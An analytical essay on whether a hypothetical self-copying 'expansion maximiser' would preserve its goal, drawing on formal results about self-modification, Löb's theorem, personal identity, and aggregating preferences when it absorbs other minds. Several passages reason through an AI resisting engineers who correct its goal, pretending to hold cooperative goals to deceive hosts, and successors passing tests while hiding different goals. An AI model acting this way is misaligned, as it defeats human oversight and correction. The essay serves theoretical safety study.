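
The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system would try to preserve its goals, and Bostrom later argued much the same. Suppose an engineer offers to rewrite an expansion maximiser so that it wants only to compose music. The maximiser judges the offer by its current goal. It predicts that after the change it would build concert halls instead of copies of itself, so it refuses. The satisfaction it would later get from the concert halls doesn't affect the decision, because its current goal is only to make copies.

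The maximiser can reason like this without being fond of its goal. It keeps its goal, as it keeps its factories, because it would spread less without them. A machine whose goal was to count sand could reason in the same way. Bostrom therefore included goal preservation in his thesis of *instrumental convergence*, which holds that agents with very different final goals tend to have reasons to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. He thought that such an agent would often have reason to eliminate threats to its goals as well as to itself, so the engineer might be in danger.

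### Three kinds of agent

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) formalized this argument in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* and found that it works for only one of three kinds of agent. At every step in their model, the agent acts on the world and chooses its utility function for the next step. Utility is always between 0 and 1, and the agent multiplies it by a discount factor *γ*, which is less than 1, for each step it has to wait.

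The three kinds differ in how they judge the future:

- A **hedonistic** agent judges each future outcome by the utility function it will have by then.
- An **ignorant** agent uses its present utility function but assumes that it will go on acting as it does now, whatever it does to itself.
- A **realistic** agent uses its present utility function and foresees how a change would alter its later actions.

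Let *u*ₙ be the agent's utility function at step *n*, and *h*ₙ everything that has happened by the end of that step. At the first step, a hedonistic agent tries to maximise the expected value of

*u*₂(*h*₁) + *γu*₃(*h*₂) + *γ*²*u*₄(*h*₃) + …

The other two try to maximise the expected value of

*u*₁(*h*₁) + *γu*₁(*h*₂) + *γ*²*u*₁(*h*₃) + …

The ignorant and realistic agents use the same sum but expect different histories. The ignorant agent expects to behave as before even if its goal changes, while the realistic agent expects its behaviour to change with its goal.

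Everitt and colleagues imagine a chess-playing program that finds a bug in its text interface. The bug lets it replace its utility function with one that returns 1 whatever happens. An expansion maximiser might find a similar bug. Suppose it earns a utility of 0.5 at each step by building copies, and *γ* is 0.9. If it uses the bug, it finishes the copies it is building in the current step, then sits idle, because nothing it does can make its new utility any higher. The three kinds of agent would value the two options as follows:

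| Agent | Keep the goal | Use the bug | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 5 | 10 | Uses the bug |
| Ignorant | 5 | 5 | Either |
| Realistic | 5 | 0.5 | Keeps the goal |

A utility of 0.5 at every step adds up to 0.5/(1 − 0.9), or 5, and a utility of 1 adds up to 10. The realistic agent predicts that no copies will follow the current step, so it values the bug at only 0.5.

Everitt and colleagues prove a general result for each kind of agent. A hedonistic agent can do no better than to give itself a utility function that always returns 1. An ignorant agent is indifferent to whether it changes itself, so it may accidentally wreck its own goal or circuits. A realistic agent that starts with the best policy by its original utility function will only change itself in ways that leave its actions just as good by that function. For example, it might rewrite its code to run faster.

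A hedonistic maximiser could stop spreading once it had changed its goal. Everitt and colleagues worry more that it would try only to survive, so that it could keep receiving its maximum score. It might then be very hard to switch off. They describe computer viruses as very simple survival agents, though a virus receives no score.

### What the theorem assumes

The result for realistic agents depends on several assumptions, including that the agent knows which of its actions will change it and how, and that it can work out the expected utility of any policy. No real machine could do the second in general.

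The most important assumption here is *modification independence*, which means that what happens next may depend on what the agent does in the world, but not on changes it has made to itself. Utility functions must not depend on those changes either. The agent then never needs to change its goal to get a better result, because it could get the same result by keeping its goal and acting as the changed agent would.

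Even then, the theorem covers only the situations that the agent reaches. The agent might change itself into something that would behave badly in a situation it knows will never arise. The theorem also leaves open whether the agent would tamper with its own inputs. A maximiser whose utility came from the reading on a copy counter could rig the counter without changing its utility function.

The proof covers only changes that the agent makes to itself, so strictly it does not apply to changes the engineer makes. Everitt and colleagues still expect a realistic agent to resist designers who want to correct a mistake in its goal. They also expect problems if the designers want the goal to improve as the agent learns, because the agent would prefer to keep the version it started with. A maximiser with a crude first idea of what counts as a copy might therefore avoid learning a better one.

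"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" describes part of its result as nearly tautological, since a realistic agent is by definition one that tries to do well by its present utility function. The paper adds to Omohundro's argument a list of the ways it can fail. A spreader that judged the future by its future goals, or failed to foresee the effects of changing itself, would lack this protection against goal change, however clever it was in other ways.

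### When giving up the goal pays

Suppose a region is full of potential hosts that can read a visitor's goals and exclude any system that wants to absorb them. If the maximiser keeps its goal, it can make 100 copies of itself outside the region. If it adopts a cooperative goal, the hosts let it in and it can make 150 copies, but all 150 will have the cooperative goal.

| Objective | Keep the goal | Adopt the cooperative goal |
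|---|---|---|
| Copy objective | 100 | 150 |
| Goal-sharing objective | 100 | 0 |

An entity with the copy objective should give up its goal, because copies count toward that goal regardless of what they want. An entity with the goal-sharing objective should refuse, because none of the 150 copies would have the goal it wants to spread. For an entity with the resource objective, the choice depends on whether it still controls matter held by cooperative copies, which in turn depends on what counts as the entity.

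Everitt and colleagues' theorem does not cover this case because it assumes modification independence, and the hosts break one half of that assumption by responding to the visitor's goal itself, not just to its behaviour. If they could see only behaviour, the visitor could act cooperatively, keep its goal and still make the 150 copies. The goal-sharing objective breaks the other half too, because it counts what systems want. In both cases the visitor is still realistic, meaning that it foresees the effects of the change and judges them by its present goal. With the copy objective, this leads it to give up the goal that Omohundro's argument implies it would keep.

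Bostrom allowed for exceptions like this one. He suggested that an agent might make keeping its promises a final goal, and let others check that it had, so that they would be willing to make deals with it.

The entity might also try to deceive the hosts. Suppose a pretender makes 150 copies with its original goal if it succeeds, but only 40 if the hosts catch it, because they warn everyone else. Let *q* be the chance that they catch it. With the goal-sharing objective, pretending is better than honestly keeping the goal if

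150(1 − *q*) + 40*q* > 100

This holds whenever *q* is below about 45%. Under the copy objective, pretending is never better than a genuine change, which is certain to yield 150 copies. So the entity that cares least about what its copies want has the least to lose by genuinely changing its goal.

The entity could also preserve its old goal by setting a timer to restore it once the hosts had let the entity in. Without a timer, the change would probably be permanent, because the new version would judge a return to the old goal by its new, cooperative goal. It would refuse for the same reason that the maximiser refused to become a composer.

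These results also depend on how far ahead the entity looks. Suppose the 100 copies that still want to spread grow in number by 10% per generation, and the 150 cooperative ones by only 5%. The first group overtakes the second after nine generations, with about 236 copies against 233. An entity with the copy objective that cared about the tenth generation would therefore keep its goal. Copies that want to spread will usually work harder at it and so increase faster, which is probably the best reason to expect Omohundro's argument to hold in most cases.

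Sometimes an agent cannot pursue its goal without changing it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to press the left of two buttons as many times as possible. Pressing the left button makes it want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button makes it want only to press the left one. If the agent refuses to let its goal change, it can never press the left button. If it accepts the changes and presses whichever button it currently wants to, five of every ten presses are on the left button.

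### Is it irrational to abandon a goal?

It may not be irrational for an agent to change its goal, even if the change makes the original goal less likely to be achieved. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that abandoning a goal does not mean failing to take a required means to any goal the agent has. The agent has not yet failed to achieve the goal while it still has it, and after dropping the goal, it no longer has that goal to achieve.

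Suppose a maximiser plans to launch 100 copies on Friday. On Monday it learns that a fault will erase its goal overnight unless it installs a patch. It spends Monday preparing for the launch and doesn't install the patch. On Friday it launches nothing, because it no longer has the goal. On this argument, the maximiser never fails to do what its goal at the time requires.

Southan and colleagues distinguish means-rationality, choosing suitable means to an end, from ends-rationality, choosing ends for good reasons. Omohundro and Bostrom claim that agents would preserve their goals simply because they are good at choosing means. Southan and colleagues reply that means-rationality does not require agents to preserve their goals. They do not deny that preserving a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, and they do not predict that intelligent machines will keep abandoning their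 goals.

An obvious reply is that the maximiser makes its mistake on Monday, when it leaves out the patch. It still intends to launch the copies then, and it knows that it will launch them only if it installs the patch, so it fails to do something necessary for its own goal. The failure to launch on Friday is a consequence of that mistake. Similarly, someone who wants to catch a train tomorrow and deliberately doesn't set an alarm has already acted irrationally.

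Southan and colleagues could answer that the alarm is different, because the traveller will still want to catch the train when it leaves. They think it is irrational for an agent to set itself up to fail only if it will still have the goal when the failure comes. But the same reasoning seems to imply that the maximiser has no reason to avoid being destroyed. If it let someone destroy it on Monday, it would have no goals on Friday either, and so no failure to avoid. Yet most people would say that an agent with plans for Friday has a reason to survive until then.

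The dispute depends on what it means to have a goal. If the maximiser's goal is that 100 copies exist on Friday, the goal fails if they don't exist then, even if the maximiser has stopped wanting them. If its goal is only never to fail at anything it currently wants, it can avoid failure equally well by giving up a want or by satisfying it. The second goal is possible, but it would be odd for a spreader, because an entity could satisfy it without spreading at all.

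An expansion maximiser has the first sort of goal, because it chooses actions by how far it expects them to make it spread. If it understands what the fault will do, it expects no expansion from preparing for the launch and skipping the patch, so it installs the patch. The timing problem may show that rationality does not *require* this, but it is no reason to expect a maximiser to do anything else. The problem matters more for agents that we know only to be rational, without knowing how they evaluate the future.

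An agent might also lose its goal without making any obvious mistake. Suppose the goal fades slowly unless the maximiser spends a minute each day refreshing it, and one missed day makes no noticeable difference. On any one day it can reasonably use the minute for something else, but if it does so every day, the goal disappears. Andreou (2023) discusses the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum's view that someone can be irrational over a period of time without being irrational at any moment in it. If Tenenbaum is right, the maximiser may have been irrational even if no single moment was.

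Another question is whether the agent has a reason to protect its goal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* describes a theory on which our reasons depend on what is independently valuable, not on what we desire. Its example is a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and knows which button to press. On this theory, his desire would not by itself give him a reason to press the button, and a maximiser's desire to spread would not give it a reason to guard that desire. The maximiser could still guard the desire effectively, and its hosts would be in no less danger.

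### How strong is the reason?

An agent may have a reason to protect its goal that isn't strong enough to act on. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take time and he might fail. Similarly, suppose a maximiser expects to make 100 copies unless a fault erases its goal before it makes any, and the chance of that fault is 5%. A lock that prevented the fault would save 5 copies on average. If building the lock used enough material for 8 copies, the maximiser would do better to take the risk.

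Gallow asked what we could predict about a superintelligent agent if we knew nothing about its desires and treated them as a random draw from all possible desires. He found a bias towards preserving its desires, which supports Bostrom, and also biases towards leaving less to chance and having more choices later. He found no bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement. A "bias" here can be very weak. If an agent has four options, any chance above 25% of choosing one of them counts as a bias towards it.

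Randomly drawn desires don't model an expansion maximiser very well, because we already know what it wants. We can also guess that it would value similar outcomes similarly. A world with 1,001 copies should be nearly as good for it as a world with 1,002, whereas random desires could make one wonderful and the other terrible. Gallow's result is more useful for a spreader whose goal is unknown. It gives us some reason, though not much, to expect such a spreader to resist changes to its goal.

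Bostrom's argument also depends on what it means for an action to promote a goal. For example, someone who wants to stay dry has no instrumental reason to put up an umbrella full of holes, because it wouldn't help. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin considers two kinds of account of promotion, one based on probability and the other on how well an action fits a goal. He argues that neither supports the conclusion that almost any superintelligent agent would have a reason to acquire extreme amounts of resources.

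His argument is about resources, but the same question arises about locking a goal. Suppose a maximiser has a 50% chance of settling the next star if it does nothing, a 60% chance if it locks its goal, and a 70% chance if it instead uses the same material to build a faster ship. Locking the goal makes settlement more likely than doing nothing would, but less likely than building the ship would. Whether the maximiser has a reason to lock its goal therefore depends on which comparison matters. A maximiser that takes the best available option would build the ship and leave its goal unlocked.

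In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) is also sceptical about instrumental convergence. He argues that fears of power-seeking AI rest on a strong version of the thesis, and that none of its leading defences establishes a version that strong. The claim that a maximiser would usually protect its goal when doing so required little sacrifice is much more modest. It concerns an agent whose goal and way of choosing we have stipulated, so it does not depend on what most possible agents would do.

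### Trusting a successor

An entity that wants to protect its goal also has to make sure that its successors will pursue that goal. This is hard if the successors reason as well as it does, because it cannot predict everything they will decide. It might try to prove in advance that whatever they decide will serve the goal. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a program of this kind, the Gödel machine, which can rewrite any part of its own code. Everitt and colleagues explain that it does so only after proving that the rewrite will increase its expected utility.

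A theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955 limits what such proofs can achieve. Let *T* be a consistent formal system that is strong enough for arithmetic, and write □*P* for "*T* proves *P*". Löb's theorem is:

If *T* proves that □*P* → *P*, then *T* proves *P*.

The statement □*P* → *P* means that if *T* proves *P*, then *P* is true. Anyone who trusts *T* will accept this for every *P*. But by Löb's theorem, *T* can prove it only when *T* can already prove *P*. For example, *T* cannot prove "if *T* proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1", because it would then prove that 0 = 1.

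Suppose a parent and its successor both reason in *T*, and the successor launches a probe only after proving that the launch serves the goal. Call the statement that it serves the goal *S*. The parent can reason as follows:

1. If the successor launches the probe, it has proved *S*, so □*S* is true.
2. If □*S* is true, then *S* is true.
3. So if the successor launches the probe, the launch serves the goal.

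The parent cannot in general prove the second step. It could if it had already proved *S* for itself, but then it would have to check every launch in advance, and there would be little point in having a successor that could think. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this problem in 2013 and called it the Löbian obstacle.

The obstacle affects any agent that rewrites itself, but it is worse for an expansion maximiser, which constantly makes successors. Exact copying does not avoid it, because an exact copy reasons in the same system as its parent. The parent will also be reasoning in that system tomorrow, so a maximiser that required a proof of this kind could not even approve leaving itself switched on.

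One way round the obstacle is to make each successor's system slightly weaker. If we add to *T* the axiom that everything *T* proves is true, a machine using the stronger system can approve a successor that uses plain *T*. Each further axiom of this kind allows one more generation. A line of machines that needed 20,000 copyings to cross the Milky Way could start with 20,000 such axioms and drop one at each copying. The last machines would have none left and could not approve successors, so an entity that wanted to spread without limit would have to stop there. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also considered leaving the number of remaining levels unspecified, so that every generation could use the same description of itself.

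Other researchers used probability instead of proof. Paul Christiano and colleagues showed in 2013 that a system can assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities and be accurate to within a tiny margin of error. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced *logical induction*, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. A reasoner that uses it comes to trust its future beliefs. Roughly, if it learned that it would later think a statement 90% likely, it would think so now. This is much closer than proof to how people trust themselves. But the result covers only beliefs, and a maximiser also needs to know what its successors will do.

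In 2025, James Payor suggested that an agent could try to prove that there will be proofs of safety at later steps, instead of proving safety directly. An outsider who trusted the system could then conclude that the agent's actions would be safe, even though the agent itself could not.

A maximiser could also test its successors instead of relying on proofs. If 1,000 trial runs of a new design produce no failures, the failure rate is probably below 0.3%. That might be good enough for one generation, but at a failure rate of 0.3% the goal would have practically no chance of surviving 20,000 generations. For an even chance, the rate would have to be below about 1 in 29,000 per generation, and the maximiser would need about 87,000 runs without a failure to be reasonably confident of that. This also assumes that successors behave the same way in the tests as they will afterwards, but a successor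 with a different goal would have a good reason to pass if it could tell that it was being tested.

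## What happens to the goal when other minds are absorbed?

An expansion maximiser keeps its goal if it takes only another mind's matter, or if it keeps that mind's skills but replaces its goal. If it absorbs the whole mind, it also takes in what that mind wants, and the combined mind will usually pursue some compromise. In general, the more of a mind the maximiser keeps, the more it can learn and the greater the risk to its own goal.

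### Taking matter and overwriting goals

If the maximiser melts down the nickel-mining robot, it keeps its own goal unchanged but loses everything the robot knew. If the robot has spent three years surveying the asteroid, the maximiser has to start the survey again.

Overwriting the robot's goal would save the survey only if the robot's skills can be separated from its motives. The philosopher Christian List's definition of an agent, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, makes this separation look easy. Like Davidson, he explains action by beliefs and desires, and he lists them as separate conditions of agency. If someone replaced his desire for tea with a desire for biscuits, he would still believe there was tea in the kitchen.

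The definition distinguishes two roles, but the same machinery might fill both. The AlphaGo network that chose good moves without searching ahead had no obvious separate part that contained the goal of winning. An engineer who wanted to make it lose would probably have to retrain it, which could damage the knowledge of Go stored in it.

An agent's goal affects what it learns, even when the two are separate. In *Five elements of group agency*, Philip Pettit (2023) describes a robot that stands fallen bottles upright, using sensors to detect whether each object is on its side and wheels and levers to reach and lift it. If its goal became knocking bottles over, it could use nearly all of this equipment. If it had to sort bottles by colour instead, it could still pick them up but might not be able to tell green from brown. The mining robot may likewise have mapped every nickel deposit on the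 asteroid and ignored the ice that the maximiser needs for fuel.

### Dividing and fusing

If the maximiser takes in the robot's whole mind, it is unclear whether the result is still the maximiser. In *Personal Identity*, the philosopher Derek Parfit (1971) first discussed the opposite case, in which a surgeon divides a man's brain and puts each half into a new body. Both people who wake up have his character and seem to remember his life. He would presumably have survived if only one half had been transplanted, and it is hard to see how a second successful transplant could kill him. But the two are different people, so he can't be identical to both, and nothing makes him one rather than the other. Parfit concluded that the man's relation to each of them contains everything that matters in ordinary survival, even though it isn't identity.

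Division neither changes an agent's goal nor resolves its conflicts, since each half inherits all of them. Parfit pointed out that a man torn between duty and desire could not solve his problem by dividing and leaving one half to do his duty, because that half would be torn in the same way. Similarly, an assimilator that had absorbed a love of music could not get rid of it by dividing.

In fusion, two people grow into one while they are unconscious. The person who wakes up can remember both lives but cannot keep all of both people's desires. Compatible desires can exist side by side. Conflicting desires cancel out if they are equally strong. Otherwise, the stronger one survives in a weaker form. In Parfit's example, a man who hates red hair and always votes Labour fuses with someone who loves red hair and always votes Conservative. The result is a floating voter who is indifferent to red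 hair.

Suppose an assimilator's desire to absorb others has strength 10, and each mind it absorbs has a desire of strength 3 to leave others alone. If opposed desires subtract, the assimilator's desire falls to 7, then 4, then 1, and after the fourth merger it mildly prefers to leave others alone. Parfit gave no such formula, and real minds might combine desires differently. Absorbing the nickel-mining robot would threaten the assimilator's goal less, since more machines can also mine more nickel.

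Parfit suggested that people could check their compatibility before fusing, perhaps by "trial fusion". An assimilator that did this could protect its goal, but it would have to reject minds with conflicting desires, even if they knew a great deal.

Fusion also makes it hard to say what counts as "more of itself". Parfit distinguished two relations between earlier and later selves. *Psychological connectedness* is a matter of degree and consists of direct links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention. *Psychological continuity* needs only an overlapping chain of such links. He imagined beings that fuse every autumn and divide every spring, so that after enough years everyone alive might be continuous with everyone who had lived before a certain date.

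If an assimilator used continuity to decide what counts as itself, it could then regard the whole population as itself, but so could the nickel robot it had absorbed long ago. If it used connectedness instead, it might conclude that hardly any of itself remained.

Division also raises a counting problem. David Lewis thought that when an operation divides a person, the two resulting people had existed all along and had shared a body until then. Parfit explains that Lewis would still count them as one person when speaking of the time before the operation. An entity with the copy objective would need a similar convention, because otherwise dividing would not increase the number of copies.

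Parfit thought that once we know all the psychological connections, we can choose whether to call a later person "me" or "one of my future selves". This may be true of people, but an entity that wants more of itself needs to define what counts as itself before it can choose its actions. The goal-sharing objective avoids this problem because it depends only on what the merged mind wants.

### When the goal no longer fits the world

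Absorbing a mind could also disrupt the maximiser's goal by giving it a better understanding of the world. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, describes an agent that must keep a region at a certain temperature, which it defines by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects. Its utility function scores arrangements of atoms, so the states in its new model have no defined score. De Blanc calls this an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the agent's model of what exists and how it behaves.

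A maximiser that counted separate machines might have such a crisis after absorbing a mind whose better model contained only patterns of activity spread over many machines. It could reject that model, but it would then make worse predictions.

De Blanc proposes translating states of the new model into states of the old one and scoring the translations. If a new state *s* translates into an old state *t* with probability *φ*(*t* | *s*), its new utility is

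*U*new(*s*) = Σ *φ*(*t* | *s*) *U*old(*t*)

where the sum covers all the old states.

To find a good translation, he also uses a second one, from the old model to the new. If an agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, works out there what an action would do, and translates the result back, the answer should be close to what the new model predicts directly. The same should hold in the other direction, and both models should also predict the same observations for the agent. A computer searches for the pair of translations with the smallest total mismatch.

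He tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four squares and wants to stand at the right end. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. It then discovers that the corridor has five squares. The table shows the best translation from ten searches. I added a column for an agent that wanted to stand on the second square from the left.

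| Square in the new model | Square in the old model | Utility if the goal was the right end | Utility if the goal was the second square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with about equal probability | 0 | About 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 0 |

The goal of standing at the right end doesn't change, but the goal of standing on the second square becomes slightly less precise, because standing on the middle square now earns half credit.

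De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a limited number of states and would take too much computation for large ones. It also considers only how states behave and what the agent observes in them, so if a maximiser valued genuine copies but not counterfeits that looked and behaved exactly alike, the translation could mix them up.

One alternative is to define the goal in terms of the agent's own inputs, since the set of possible inputs stays the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because the agent might manipulate its inputs, just as a maximiser might tamper with its copy counter.

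Overwriting the mining robot's goal also requires translating the maximiser's goal. The robot's model may include ore, drills and slopes but nothing that corresponds to a copy of the maximiser. The maximiser would have to express its goal in terms of ore and drills, or replace the model and lose much of what the robot knew about mining.

### Adding up what the parties want

Suppose the maximiser and the robot agree about how the world works but want different things. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved a theorem about how a group's preferences can depend on those of its members. Applied to a merger, it assumes that both parties and the merged mind meet von Neumann and Morgenstern's four conditions, and that the merged mind shares any preference or indifference the parties have in common. Its utility function must then be a weighted sum of theirs, apart from a constant that makes no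 difference to its choices:

*U* = *w*₁*U*₁ + *w*₂*U*₂

For example, the merged mind might choose among three uses for an asteroid:

| Use of the asteroid | Maximiser's utility | Robot's utility | Sum with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn it all into copies | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Make some copies and stockpile some nickel | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Stockpile all the nickel | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

With equal weights, the merged mind chooses the compromise. If the maximiser's weight is above 0.7, it turns the whole asteroid into copies, although the robot's preferences could still affect other decisions.

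The theorem does not determine the weights. They also depend on how we measure utility, since doubling all the robot's utilities has the same effect as doubling its weight. If every newly absorbed mind gets 10% of the total weight and the existing weights shrink in proportion, the original goal has less than half the weight after seven mergers and less than a tenth after 22.

Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, shows that if the merged mind violates shared preferences only slightly, its utility function stays close to a weighted sum of the parties' utility functions. The gap is at most half the size of the violation allowed. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, extend the idea to parties with incomplete preferences, such as an entity with no exchange rate between tonnes and copies. They represent each party by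 a set of utility functions. For any choice of one function from each set, the group has a utility function that is a weighted sum of the chosen functions.

A maximiser might accept a merger that diluted its goal if the merger made it sufficiently more capable. Suppose it could make 100 copies alone, while the merged mind could make 180 if it spent all its effort on copying. If the merged mind spent only 70% of its effort on copying, it would still make 126. The merger is therefore worthwhile under the copy objective, but under the goal-sharing objective it is worthwhile only if enough of the copies have the original goal without the robot's wants. Under either objective, the maximiser would do better still if it could get the robot's knowledge without its wants, so the robot has to be able to withhold what it knows.

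### When the parties make different predictions

If the parties have different beliefs, fixed weights can leave both of them worse off by their own estimates. *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017) considers two parties who build a machine to act for them. A policy for the machine is *Pareto optimal* if no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other, where each party judges by its own beliefs.

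Critch proves that a Pareto optimal policy for a machine has to estimate each party's utility using that party's own beliefs. It also has to multiply each party's weight by the probability that party assigned to what the machine has observed.

Suppose the maximiser and the robot start with equal weights, and the machine finds nickel at a site. The robot had given this a probability of 0.8, and the maximiser had given it 0.2. Their weights become 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4 and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, which rescale to 0.8 for the robot and 0.2 for the maximiser. If the machine finds nickel at a second site, and the two had given the same probabilities as before, the weights become about 0.94 and 0.06. A party that had given the outcome a probability of zero would lose all its weight permanently.

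Critch uses an example about a cake to explain why both parties would agree to this. Alice and Bob each get 30 units of utility from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Their robot will see the cake as either red or green. Alice is 90% sure it will look red, and Bob is 90% sure it will look green. If the robot gives Alice the cake when it looks red and Bob the cake when it looks green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27 units, whereas sharing would give each 20. A machine that always maximised the same weighted sum of their utilities could not carry out this bet.

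But Alice and Bob can't both be right. If the colours are in fact equally likely, each will get only 15 units on average, less than they would get by sharing. The policy is efficient only according to the estimates they made beforehand.

For a maximiser that bargained this way, the minds with the most useful knowledge would be the most dangerous to absorb. If the maximiser knew little and absorbed experts, their accurate predictions would give them more and more influence over what the merged mind did. Critch notes that a person whose priorities shifted like this might feel they were discovering the answer to a moral question. The maximiser might similarly feel it was finding out how much nickel really mattered.

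The result assumes that the parties know each other's beliefs and still disagree. Minds that pooled their memories might soon agree, and the weights would then stop shifting. If the minds agreed from the start, Critch's formula would reduce to Harsanyi's. The parties might lie about their beliefs to get a better deal, a problem Critch leaves for later work.

### Minds that vote

An assimilator could also keep the minds it absorbed distinct and let them decide questions by majority vote. Suppose three minds vote on whether to travel to a star:

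| | Is there nickel at the star? | Can the ship reach the star? | Is there nickel there that the ship can reach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mind A | Yes | No | No |
| Mind B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Mind C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each mind is consistent, but the majority's answers contradict one another. The group might start building a ship because of its first two answers, then refuse to launch it because of the third. List and Pettit call this the *discursive dilemma*. In 2002 they proved that roughly any procedure that settles each question using only the members' views on that question can produce contradictions, not just majority voting.

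Pettit suggests checking each vote against earlier ones. If the votes conflict, the members discuss which to reverse. Whichever they reverse, the group ends up holding a view that most of its members reject. If nobody gives way, the group may have to dissolve. The group could also avoid this particular contradiction by averaging probabilities instead of counting votes. If each mind is certain of its answers, the averages are 2/3, 2/3 and 1/3, which are consistent.

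Pettit lists five elements of group agency:

- The group pursues its goals flexibly as circumstances change.
- Its members knowingly go along with what it requires of them, though perhaps unwillingly.
- They authorise a voice to settle what the group believes and wants.
- They construct this voice themselves, so that it can remain consistent when their votes conflict.
- The group can make and honour commitments.

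The first four conditions might strictly be enough, but Pettit thinks a group that meets them will inevitably be capable of the fifth. Strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child act together, but they do not meet the first condition, because nothing about how they are organised determines what they would do if the child were stuck on a cliff instead.

The members' consent can be minimal. Workers who would otherwise starve can still be part of a company. But Pettit does not think humans could form a group agent automatically, as bees do. If the Borg's implants make captives act without any choice, the captives are more like bees in a hive or cells in a body than members of a group.

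A group can also avoid contradictions by letting one consistent member decide everything. Pettit says we might regard such a group as a single individual with extra power, not as a group agent. An assimilator that made every decision for its absorbed minds could keep its original goal. If it let them share in the decisions, the group could be an agent, but its goal might change.

List adds that disagreement among members does not stop a group from being an agent, as long as we need to treat it as one to explain what it does. Conflict can still weaken an assimilator's control. The parts of a merged body can compete long after the merger, as happens with fused sea squirts and mitochondria. If the parts stop depending on one another, they may no longer form one individual.

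### What the maximiser would give up

Each way of absorbing a mind involves a different loss:

| What the maximiser does | Does its original goal persist? | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Melts the mind down | Yes | All the mind's knowledge and skills |
| Overwrites the mind's goal | Yes, if it can separate the skills from the motives and translate its own goal into the mind's model | Skills and knowledge that depended on the old goal or model |
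| Takes in the mind but overrules it | Yes, for as long as it stays in control | The effort needed to keep control, and any advice it ignores |
| Shares control by weights | Only as part of a compromise, and its share may shrink | Some of the resources it would have used to expand |
| Lets the absorbed minds vote | Only if enough of them support it | Time spent resolving contradictions, and possibly the group itself |

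The maximiser could also question the robot before melting it down. It might then learn where the nickel was without acquiring any desire to stockpile it. But it would learn only what the robot could explain and was willing to tell truthfully, and a skill such as drilling through loose rock may be hard to put into words. If the robot taught it a better theory of physics, the maximiser might still have to work out what its own goal meant in that theory.

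## Does expansion require genuine intelligence?

An entity can expand without any intelligence, as viruses do. Wanting to expand takes a little intelligence, because an expansion maximiser has to predict the results of its actions. How much more it needs depends mostly on whether anything resists it. The answer also depends on whether "intelligence" means success in many environments, efficient learning or understanding, since an entity could have one of these without the others.

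### Success in many environments

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. To turn this into a number, they imagine testing an agent *π* in every environment that a computer could in principle simulate. Each environment *μ* gives out rewards that add up to at most 1, and *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total that the agent can expect to collect there. The agent's intelligence is

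*Υ*(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

where the sum covers all the environments. *K*(*μ*) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count most.

Suppose there are only three environments. One rewards turning undefended rock into machines, another rewards getting past locks that keep changing, and the third rewards bargaining. Grey goo is perfect at the first task and useless at the others, while a planner does fairly well at all of them:

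| Environment | Weight | Grey goo | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended rock | 1/2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Changing locks | 1/4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| Bargaining | 1/8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| **Weighted total** | | **0.5** | **0.7** |

The planner is more intelligent by this measure, although the goo is better at the task with the most weight. But if the locks and the bargaining each took two more bits to describe, their weights would fall to 1/16 and 1/32, and the goo would score higher, by 0.5 to 0.475. Legg and Hutter justify the weights by Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes their attempt to connect intelligence with performance in many environments but rejects this justification. No computer can calculate *K* in general, so the formula defines intelligence but is not a practical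 test for it.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov, would score very low on Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence because it can only play chess. They rank it below a simple program that records which actions earned the most reward after each observation and usually repeats them.

In Legg and Hutter's measure of intelligence, the environment provides rewards and the agent's only goal is to collect them. They chose this design so that they could give the same agent many different tasks. As a result, the score does not measure how well an expansion maximiser pursues its own goal. In an environment that rewarded leaving the neighbours alone, a brilliant maximiser might absorb them anyway and score zero. Legg and Hutter accept that a separate goal system, which interprets the state of the environment and rewards the agent accordingly, would be more accurate. If that system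 based rewards on the number of copies the maximiser made of itself, the score would show how good it was at spreading. But grey goo would get a score too, because the formula depends only on what a system does and not on whether it has a goal.

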